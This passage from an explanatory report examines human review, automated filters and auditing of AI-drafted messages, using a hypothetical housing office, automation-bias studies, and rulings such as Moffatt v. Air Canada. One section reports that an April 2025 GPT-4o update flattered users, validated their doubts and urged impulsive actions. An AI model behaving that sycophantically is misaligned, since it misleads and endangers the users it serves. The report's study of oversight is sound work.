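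Staff may also hesitate to switch the system off, because the office would then have to write 10,000 replies a month by hand, perhaps with caseworkers who are out of practice. They may be tempted to call an alarm a fluke or quietly raise the threshold. The office can guard against this by agreeing beforehand what each alarm will trigger. For example, nine wrong deadlines in a sample could automatically send all deadline letters back to human approval, which is much less drastic than shutting the whole system down.

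### New York City's audit law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires yearly bias audits of software used for hiring and promotion. It does not cover messages or require continuous audits, but it is a useful example because it has been in force since July 2023 and others have examined how it works. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), employers may not use an automated tool for employment decisions unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices.

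*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains that the independent auditor must publish an "impact ratio" for each race or gender category, which is the share of people the tool selects from that category divided by the share it selects from the most favoured one. The law leaves much else open, and according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the auditor has to decide how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) draws on audits under the law and reports problems with the data, the groups covered and the choice of measures.

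In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reports on a Stanford study that found discrimination by race and role in tools that had passed bias audits. This can happen if, to take a hypothetical case, a tool selects 60% of white and 40% of Black applicants for office jobs, and the reverse for warehouse jobs. If equal numbers of each group apply for each job, both groups have an overall selection rate of 50% and the impact ratio is a perfect 1.

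Few employers published audits at first. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a count of only 19 in the law's first six months and notes that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies. The law covers tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, so an employer can conclude that it is exempt because a recruiter makes the final decision. Nobody knows how many employers use such tools, so the count can't show how many broke the law.

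In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT company, gives some of the audit's figures. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the state's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in two years. When the auditors made 12 calls to test how the city handled complaints, staff routed three correctly.

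Two complaints don't show that the tools were fair, because people can't complain about a tool they don't know was used. According to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), the department struggled to identify violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, and applicants often didn't know a tool had screened them. Tenants are in a similar position because each sees only her own letter.

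Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. They list its failings as limited proactive enforcement, inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete records and inadequate reviews of the bias audits that employers publish. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), by November 2026 the department had a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and had become more aggressive in general about enforcing the laws it administers. With more staff, it could inspect employers without waiting for complaints.

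## The three safeguards compared and combined

Each of the three safeguards can catch harms that the others tend to miss, provided it works as intended:

| | Human review | Automated detection | Continuous auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Looks at** | One message | One message, or a batch when comparing groups | A stream of messages over time |
| **Acts** | Usually before sending | Before sending for single drafts; before launch or later for group comparisons | Mostly after sending |
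| **False statements** | Yes, with the records open | Yes, if the right record is available | Yes, in the messages sampled |
| **Omissions** | Yes, if the reviewer knows what a good answer contains | Partly, with a list of required content | Yes, if the scorers look for them |
| **Promises the sender can't keep** | Yes, if the reviewer knows the office's staff and powers | Only where a record or rule covers them | Yes, by checking what happened |
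| **Unequal treatment** | Rarely, unless one message is offensive | Yes, by comparing groups | Yes, including gaps that open later |
| **Main cost** | Staff time for every message | Building and testing it, and handling false alarms | Keeping logs, scoring samples and tracing causes |
| **Typical failure** | The reviewer approves a plausible draft | It misses faults nobody designed it to find | It finds the fault after the harm, or nobody acts |

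Only a check before sending can keep a faulty message from reaching the recipient. An audit runs later, when it is often possible to tell whether a letter was right. A caseworker approving a letter that promises a plumber's visit can only see whether someone has booked the plumber, while an audit can compare the visits the housing office promised in March with the visits that took place.

Software is weakest at catching omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on 500 pairs of clinical notes. The notes in each pair differed by one error, either a missing fact or an added or altered one. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5, eight versions of the judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts and only 0.50 to 0.63 on missing ones.

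Rewording the judge's instructions did not solve the problem. Having the model list the facts from the consultation and then look for each one in the note helped more. One such method flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the clean ones, and another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. *One note in three* (2026), a companion study, concludes that finding these failures is still mainly a job for human reviewers.

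People also find omissions hard to spot, but Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught them about as often as factual errors. Omissions may therefore be a particular weakness of model judges.

The housing office can narrow the gap by listing what each type of letter must contain. Once someone has put the hardship fund on the list for letters about arrears, software only has to check whether a draft mentions it. Caseworkers can then concentrate on anything a particular tenant needs that isn't on the list.

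### When two safeguards miss the same errors

Suppose the office's caseworkers read all 10,000 drafts and miss two thirds of the faulty ones, while a filter checks the same drafts and misses a fifth. If the misses are unrelated, both miss ⅔ × ⅕ of the errors, or 13.3%, and 67 of the 500 faulty replies get through. In general:

share both miss = m₁m₂ + r × √[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)]

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the misses. r is zero if the misses are unrelated and positive if the two safeguards tend to miss the same errors. With r = 0.3, the share is 0.133 + 0.3 × 0.189, or 19%, so about 95 faulty replies get through.

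A correlation of 0.3 is close to the maximum possible in this case. The filter misses only 100 errors, so at most 100 can get past both safeguards, which limits the correlation to about 0.35. Caseworkers catch 33 of those 100 errors if the two safeguards' misses are unrelated, but only about five if the correlation is 0.3. At that correlation, the office would spend 500 hours a month to stop about five errors that the filter missed.

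*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies an equivalent formula to radiologists who look for breast cancer with software that marks suspicious areas on X-ray images. The radiologist and the software can tend to miss the same cancers even if they work separately, because some images are hard for both.

The same can happen with letters. Suppose 400 of the 500 errors are false statements and 100 are omissions. The filter misses 20 false statements and 80 omissions, and the caseworkers miss 240 false statements and 93 omissions. If the misses are unrelated within each kind, about 12 false statements and 74 omissions get past both safeguards. The total is 86 errors, compared with the 67 expected if the misses were unrelated across all 500.

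If the caseworkers instead missed two thirds of each kind, the figure would be 67 again. The figure depends on how well they catch the errors the filter misses. Strigini and colleagues make the same point about software, which could be very useful if it detected the cancers radiologists find hardest, even if it did much worse on the rest.

Some evidence on whether human and AI reviewers miss the same problems comes from computer code, where bugs found after a change is accepted are ones that human reviewers missed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes to open-source software, each with a known bug. The best one found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before accepting the change, but only 64.2% of those that people found afterwards. This suggests that human and AI reviewers miss some of the same bugs,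 although the researchers collected the two sets of bugs in different ways.

Written instructions gave a different result. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) collected 1,962 concerns that people had raised about files that tell AI coding agents how to behave. Three AI reviewers raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of these. Completeness and factual correctness made up 24.6% of people's concerns but 5.4% of those from AI reviewers, which commented more on structure. These AI reviewers could not have replaced the people, though the study can't show how many faults both missed because it started from what people had noticed.

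### What happens to a flagged draft

The figures of 67 and 95 assume that the office corrects every faulty draft that either the caseworkers or the filter flags. An office might instead have caseworkers read only the flagged drafts and decide which flags to accept. If they recognise a third of the errors in those drafts, they correct only 133 of the 400 faulty drafts the filter caught, and 367 faulty replies go out, more than with either safeguard alone. A flag that names the fault and quotes the record should be harder to dismiss than a bare warning.

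Corrections can also fail. If staff mishandle one in ten flagged errors, 43 faulty replies get through on top of the 67, which is more than a correlation of 0.3 adds.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 31% of the runs, a deviation was flagged but never removed. The sample leaves out runs that a correction rescued, and agents may respond differently from caseworkers. Still, an office that only counts flags won't know whether anyone fixed the flagged letters.

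False alarms add up as well. If caseworkers wrongly stop 2% of the sound drafts and the filter wrongly stops 5%, and these mistakes are unrelated, together they hold up about 655 sound drafts a month.

### How a filter can make reviewers less careful

People may search differently when they know that software is searching too. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), 20 readers used software to help them look for cancer in 60 sets of breast X-rays. Thirty sets showed cancer, and the researchers chose them so that the software failed to mark 20 of the cancers correctly. Another 19 readers viewed the same images without software.

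Readers with the software found only 52% of the cancers, significantly fewer than readers without it. The difference was greatest for cancers the software had failed to mark. The researchers did not assign readers at random and deliberately included many software failures, so the result does not show that such software does more harm than good in practice.

*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* suggests that a mark from the software draws attention to one area, and people then search the others less. In one of its experiments, participants were also more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass when the mark was wrong. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, describe earlier research in which misses and false alarms rose when the software failed.

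Reviewers can also have a good reason to relax their checks. Once the housing office's filter has removed the 875 drafts it flags, only 100 of the remaining 9,125 are faulty, or 1.1%. Suppose a three-minute check costs £1 in staff time and finds a third of the errors, and each error costs tenants £109 on average. A check then prevents about £1.82 of harm per draft before filtering but only £0.40 afterwards, which is less than the check costs.

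*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this kind of trade-off on an AI reviewer, which checked more when the researchers told it that errors were more common. People may react similarly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with better AI evaluated CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with deliberately imperfect AI.

Relaxing is dangerous if the filter is weaker than reviewers think. Suppose it catches only 10% of the errors, and the caseworkers' catch rate on the rest falls from 33% to 20%. Then 360 faulty replies get through, compared with 333 without a filter. Hiding the flags until the caseworker has read the draft would protect against this but take more time.

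### Experiments with people and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed the 106 experiments mentioned earlier, which date from January 2020 to June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a unit based on how much results vary), but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were in tasks where people chose between fixed options, which resemble deciding whether to approve a draft.

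In one experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%. When classifying photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. The researchers suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did worse by 0.35 than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so the second figure is based on much less evidence.

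Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only an association, but it supports having software compare dates with the policy while a caseworker rings the repairs desk, instead of having both judge the whole letter.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of short programs in which the researchers had planted faults. Some worked alone, and others started from a review by GPT-4.

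GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted faults on average. Developers found a median of 50% whether or not they had these reviews. Those who had them would have found roughly 71% if they had also searched as effectively as developers working alone, and if their misses had been unrelated to the AI's. Instead, they concentrated on the places the AI had pointed out. They reported more minor problems but no more serious ones, and they saved no time.

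The experiment was small and AI reviewers have improved greatly since. When the researchers gave developers a supposed AI review that listed every planted fault, the developers usually reported all of them. Better software can therefore help find more faults even if people add little. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing people the AI's review only after they have finished their own.

### How much review a system needs

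A good filter can also reduce the number of cases people have to read. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, had 16 AI systems answer 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone had developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system stated its confidence, and answers below a threshold would go to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × success rate of review

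The researchers chose the thresholds on half the cases and tested them on the other half. Alone, GPT-5.4 was 72.8% accurate and Claude Sonnet 5 was 72.5% accurate. To meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review for 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 for 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong than GPT-5.4's was.

These figures depend on the assumption that clinicians would resolve 90% of the reviewed cases correctly. The arrangement would still meet the target if they resolved about 81% correctly with GPT-5.4 or 68% with Sonnet 5. In the earlier simulation, however, physicians caught only a third of faulty messages. If clinicians fixed wrong answers at that rate and left correct ones alone, by a rough calculation they would resolve 76% of cases correctly with GPT-5.4 and 64% with Sonnet 5, and neither system would meet the target.

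None of these experiments measured how many faulty letters or patient messages get past a reviewer and a filter together. The housing office could find out by planting known errors in test letters and comparing how many get past caseworkers alone, the filter alone, and caseworkers who see the filter's flags either before or after reading the draft.

### An update that passed its tests

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' doubts against the good results, and it released the update.

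OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a fault could reach many of them within days.

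The checks before release may have shared a weakness. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Its trials with users also rely on such ratings, so a model that has learned to please users is likely to do well in them.

The expert testers noticed a problem that the metrics didn't show, but OpenAI overrode their doubts and later called that the wrong decision. It has since committed to blocking launches over such doubts, even when the metrics look good. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had doubts about updates that turned out well, so outsiders can't judge their false alarm rate. A housing office could treat a caseworker's doubts as a reason to run more tests before deciding whether to stop the system.

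### Which messages a person should approve

If reviewers spend the same three minutes on every draft, a message about office hours gets as much time as one about eviction. In an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim recommend reserving human approval for decisions with financial, legal or health consequences. A chatbot telling a customer where to find a form may need only periodic oversight, while a reimbursement may need a person's approval.

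At the housing office, approval makes sense for letters that state a deadline, demand money, refuse a request or promise a repair. The office can send replies about opening hours automatically and check a sample, because a tenant can easily notice and recover from most mistakes in them.

Some replies should not start from an AI draft. If a tenant reports violence at home, the most important step is to assess the danger, and a reviewer may adopt the draft's assessment, as the oncologists seem to have done. A person should therefore make that assessment and write the reply. A gas leak is too urgent for an approval queue, so the tenant should immediately get a fixed message with the emergency number, then a call from staff.

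Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 monthly replies need approval, and they contain 45 of the 50 errors that cost £1,000 each and 90 of the 450 that cost £10 each. If caseworkers catch a third of both kinds, reading these 2,000 replies prevents about £15,300 of harm in 100 hours. Reading all 10,000 prevents about £18,200 in 500 hours. If spending twice as long on each of the 2,000 replies raised the catch rate to a half, caseworkers would prevent £22,950 of harm in 200 hours, though extra time doesn't always improve checking.

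The other 8,000 replies still contain 365 errors, five of which cost £1,000 each. A random sample of 400 replies would include about 18 of the errors but have only a 23% chance of including any of the five costly ones.

### Weaknesses of the routing signals

Sorting letters by subject is simple, but it fails when a letter covers several subjects. A program might file a letter under repairs because it is mostly about a leaking tap, and miss a final line about a court summons.

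Sorting by the amount of money at stake has a different problem, since £40 can matter more to one tenant than £400 to another. The draft may also have the amount wrong. If it says £60 when the tenant owes £600, a rule that sends letters about more than £500 to a caseworker won't apply. The office should therefore route letters using the tenant's message and the records, not the draft alone.

The model's stated confidence is convenient but often uninformative. In the study by Chatrath and colleagues, the chance that a system gave higher confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a wrong one ranged from 56% to 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. The stated confidence of Gemini models was 100% in up to 73% of cases. One of them produced only five confidence values, and the procedure could meet the target only by sending every case to a person. A model given last year's appeals policy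 may also assign high confidence to the wrong deadline.

A filter's score shares the filter's weaknesses, including its difficulty with omissions. Complexity is another possible signal. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* found that AI reviewers caught fewer bugs in large, mixed changes, and it recommends matching the amount of review to each change's complexity. But a short, simple letter can still leave out the hardship fund.

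The office could also require a reviewer to approve every letter to a vulnerable tenant. However, its records of disability or illness will be incomplete, and approval could delay replies to the people it is meant to protect. The office would have to give those letters priority.

Whatever signals the office uses to route replies, it can have caseworkers read a small random sample of those that would otherwise skip approval. The errors they find will show what the routing misses, and the office should repeat this check whenever the model changes.

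## Does requiring a human reviewer protect recipients or shift the blame?

An organisation can choose for itself which messages a person should approve. A legislator or regulator could instead make approval compulsory for every AI-drafted message. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

- A person can recognise faults that the model cannot.
- Reviewers will recognise them often enough to make a real difference.
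- Reviewers have the power to stop a faulty message.
- Recipients can hold someone to account if a faulty message still goes out.

Requiring a human reviewer can make someone accountable without protecting recipients. If a caseworker approves every AI-written draft without reading it, a tenant who misses her appeal deadline because of an error in the message can blame the caseworker, but the review did nothing to prevent the error.

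### Support and objections

People can recognise some faults that a model can't, because they can check facts it has no record of, for instance by ringing the repairs desk. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites an evaluation which found that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that helps them decide which families to investigate.

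Green nevertheless thinks that reviewing the system's work is harder than doing it. Governments adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. This objection is weaker for letters than for predictions of whether a defendant will commit another crime, because a caseworker can look up facts such as the appeal period.

It is much more doubtful that reviewers catch enough faults. The best evidence that they do is that the transcriptionists removed 91% of the significant errors in dictated medical notes, but the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty replies to patients, which is the strongest evidence against it. Training may not solve the problem, since Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output.

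A reviewer in the loop can by definition stop a message, but only one message at a time. A caseworker who fixes an incorrect 28-day deadline may have no authority to delete the outdated policy that caused the error, so it comes back in the next draft.

People can also misuse the power to override a model. Green reports that US judges frequently overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and that they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Caseworkers could introduce similar bias when they edit letters, and the housing office would miss this bias if its paired tests covered only the model's drafts.

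The argument for accountability is that reviewers may take more care if they expect to answer for the result, and that a harmed recipient needs someone who has to put things right. The objection is that the person blamed may not be the one who could have prevented the harm.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 laws, bills and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made by "solely" automated means, 14 emphasise that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

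Green finds that none of these approaches reliably protects people as promised. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Staff already have discretion in most high-stakes settings and tend to use it in ways that make outcomes worse. None of the seven documents defines "meaningful". The European Commission's newer definition of human review at least requires a fact-check but sets no minimum catch rate.

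Green also argues that the rules do harm, because they make flawed systems look safe to use. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court still let judges consult the program's score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because a score that never changes a sentence is useless, while one that does brings back the worries about error and bias.

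This dilemma applies less to AI-drafted letters. A draft can save typing even if the reviewer makes every substantive decision, whereas a risk score's only purpose is to influence the decision. But the office would have to show that drafts still save time when caseworkers check them properly, and the clinical pilots found little time saved.

Green wants agencies to justify a system before they use it. An agency would write a report showing that the use crosses no "red line", that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual judgement, and that the system is reliable enough for what is at stake. If the plan relies on reviewers, the agency would also test how well people oversee the system, preferably starting with lay people and then moving to practitioners. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the agency could use the system. One of Green's models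 is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

The housing office could do this by planting errors in a batch of test drafts, publishing the share its caseworkers caught, and letting the council decide whether to go ahead. The office would then have to prove that its reviewers catch errors, which seems right given how many reviewers have missed in researchers' tests.

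The proposal also has weaknesses. A supplier may replace the model within a year, so the evidence behind an approval can go out of date. Green also asks for monitoring after adoption, but someone would have to decide which changes need a new vote. Councillors can approve a report without reading it, just as caseworkers can approve a letter without reading it. The proposal is for government bodies, so private clinics, newsrooms and airlines would need some other reason to test their reviewers.

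### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the system, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators misread the situation and shut off emergency pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misleadingly stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Elish accepts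 that the operators made mistakes, but argues that the focus on them hid the role of designers, managers and regulators.

Green describes a more recent example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

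*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a medical chatbot that recommends the wrong medicines, where the blame falls on the nurse who now has to catch its errors. Darapaneni and colleagues discuss a reviewer who approved 300 proposals a day from an AI agent that services loans, including proposals to freeze accounts. In an eight-hour day, that leaves 96 seconds for each. They treat the approvals as evidence of badly designed oversight and point out that the organisation remains accountable under data protection law. They would correct the fault earlier, where the system drew a wrong inference about customers.

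Not everyone who takes the blame for an AI error is in a crumple zone. The New York Times reporter who published a false quotation chose to use the AI tool and could have watched the speech. A caseworker with thirty seconds per draft and no access to the repair log has much less chance to catch an error. A fair test is whether the reviewer had the time, records and authority to find and stop that error. The housing office can apply this test later only if it records how many drafts each caseworker had to clear each day.

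### More drafts than reviewers can read

Even a well-informed reviewer with real authority can run out of time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit as:

V × L ≤ C

Naito argues that review becomes nominal once reviewers persistently have less time than they need to properly review every text that requires it.

Reviewing the housing office's 10,000 monthly replies at three minutes each takes 500 hours. If caseworkers have only 400 hours, they can leave 2,000 drafts unread, cut each review to 2.4 minutes or let a queue build up. After three months the queue would contain 6,000 drafts, and a new letter would wait about three weeks for a reply, longer than the 14 days a tenant has to appeal.

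Managers may not notice that review is failing, because rushed reviewers report fewer errors. Suppose the caseworkers go from catching a third of faulty replies to catching a fifth. Logged corrections would fall from 167 to 100 a month, which looks like an improvement, but the number of faulty replies sent would rise from 333 to 400.

Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get less time per application after certain promotions. They then searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

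If the load grows by a fixed percentage each year, steady hiring only delays the problem. Suppose the office starts with 750 hours of reviewers' time a month for 500 hours of work, the work grows by 30% a year, and each year the office adds another 75 hours a month. The work exceeds the reviewers' time after t years, where:

1.3ᵗ = 1.5 × (1 + 0.1t)

This gives about two years and four months, compared with a year and a half without the hiring.

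The growth rate in this example is an assumption, and Naito calls the capacity limit an uncalibrated hypothesis. The argument concerns institutions that take submissions from anyone, such as patent offices and courts. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito excludes diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the institution controls its caseload and may be able to keep up by improving its staffing.

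The housing office is somewhere in between. It has a limited number of tenants, but they may start using AI to write more often and at greater length. A publisher such as Quartz sets its own volume, so if its reporter has nine minutes for each story, that is management's choice.

Naito proposes capping the time reviewers spend and limiting what enters the queue. An institution would use its own records to set the cap below the workload at which errors start to rise. It would also plant errors to check that review stays effective. People who exceed their allowance of submissions would have to spend some of their own time on each extra one. That would be unfair to a tenant who has to write repeatedly because a tap keeps leaking, but the office could reduce its load by answering simple questions with fixed templates.

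A more accurate model may not solve the problem either. If the error rate fell from 5% to 3% but the number of replies doubled from 10,000 to 20,000, faulty drafts would rise from 500 to 600. Still, each reply would be less likely to be wrong, so the higher total isn't by itself a reason to reject the new model.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada and later rulings

Supporters of compulsory review can reply that a shortage of reviewers usually results from a budget decision. An office can hire more caseworkers, test them with planted errors, and send fewer AI-drafted letters if they miss too many. Legal liability could give it a reason to take these steps.

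In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page the chatbot linked to said the policy didn't cover requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two flights at full fare, and the airline refused a partial refund.

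In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

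Air Canada had to pay even though the tribunal identified no employee who had approved the answer. An organisation can therefore be accountable without a human reviewer.

Two German courts reached similar conclusions in May 2026. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a case in Hamm about a cosmetic treatment company whose chatbot falsely called its two managing directors medical specialists. The court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. It took the fact that the company had quickly stopped the false answers after a complaint as evidence that the company controlled the chatbot. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

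In the other case, a Munich court issued an interim injunction against Google, whose AI Overviews had falsely linked publishers to scams. According to the headnotes to the ruling (LG München I, 2026), these AI-written summaries count as Google's own content. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that the court also rejected the defence that users should verify what they read. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was set to appeal. Both German courts ordered a company to stop making false statements, whereas Moffatt received compensation.

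The Hangzhou Internet Court in China decided the other way in January 2026. A user named Liang sued the developer of an AI system that invented a university campus and then promised compensation if it was wrong. According to Sixth Tone, the court held that an AI system can't make a legally binding promise by itself and that the developer hadn't authorised it to make one on the company's behalf. The law firm Gowling WLG reports that the judgment is final and that Chinese courts ask whether the provider was at fault. Liang asked a general AI system about an unrelated university, whereas Moffatt asked an airline about its own fares. A housing office writing to its tenants is in much the same position as the airline.

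DLA Piper knew of no similar US decision as of June 2026. A California law enacted in 2025, AB 316, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm", but lets them present evidence that others, including the victim, were partly at fault.

An experiment with mock jurors suggests that this exception could matter. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) found that many jurors blamed the AI system when they could assign it fault, and otherwise often blamed the victim, the AI's user or both. Jurors might, for example, blame a tenant for not checking her appeal deadline. The paper suggests joint and several liability for organisations and people who use generative AI carelessly, which would let a victim claim the full amount from any one of those responsible.

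### Whether liability pays for review

In the earlier example, caseworkers who read all 10,000 drafts and catch a third of the errors prevent about £18,200 of harm a month. Each check takes three minutes and costs £1, so the review costs £10,000. That makes it worthwhile for the office and tenants combined, but the office pays for a benefit that goes to the tenants.

If the office had to compensate every harmed tenant in full, paying for review would save it money. If tenants recovered only a tenth of their losses, review would cost the office £10,000 a month and save it about £1,820. To break even, tenants would have to recover about 55% of their losses, which is unlikely when most errors cost £10. Many tenants would never find out that a letter was wrong, and claims can be slow. Moffatt got a decision on a C$880 claim 15 months after buying the first ticket.

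Liability also gives an office a reason to use any cheap way of reducing errors, such as better records or fixed templates, so it encourages human review only where that is good value. Where liability depends on whether the sender took reasonable care, as in Moffatt's case, an office could offer its review log as a defence. The court would give the office a reason to make review work if it asked how much time reviewers had and how many planted errors they caught, but accepting a list of approvals would encourage review in name only.

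### A person who takes responsibility

Recipients may want a person to take responsibility for a message even if review doesn't make it more accurate. Green cites research in which people considered algorithms' decisions less fair and trustworthy than human ones and found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. Those studies date from 2018 and concern decisions about people, so they may not apply to a letter about a plumber's visit. Wanting a person to be responsible seems most reasonable when the news is bad. A tenant facing eviction may want to know that somebody has considered her circumstances. Putting a caseworker's name on a letter that no caseworker has read would mislead her into thinking somebody had.

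The office could partly meet this wish by giving tenants the name of a caseworker who can correct mistakes after a letter goes out. But Green objects that a right to human intervention after the fact burdens people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use it. A named contact is therefore useful alongside checks before sending, but can't adequately replace them when a letter sets a deadline.

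### Which premises depend on working conditions

Organisations can be accountable whatever their reviewers' working conditions, as Moffatt's case shows. Caseworkers can also learn things that the model has no record of, but this helps tenants only if caseworkers have time to ask.

Whether reviewers catch enough errors depends heavily on their time, records and training, and on how many drafts they must read. They can stop a message only if the office carries out their decisions, and stopping it does little good if they have no time to write a replacement. It is fair to hold an individual reviewer to account only where these conditions are met.

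A rule that only requires a reviewer would prevent some harm, since even reviewers who miss most errors catch some. But an office could comply by giving each caseworker hundreds of drafts a day, and then blame the caseworkers for the errors they missed.
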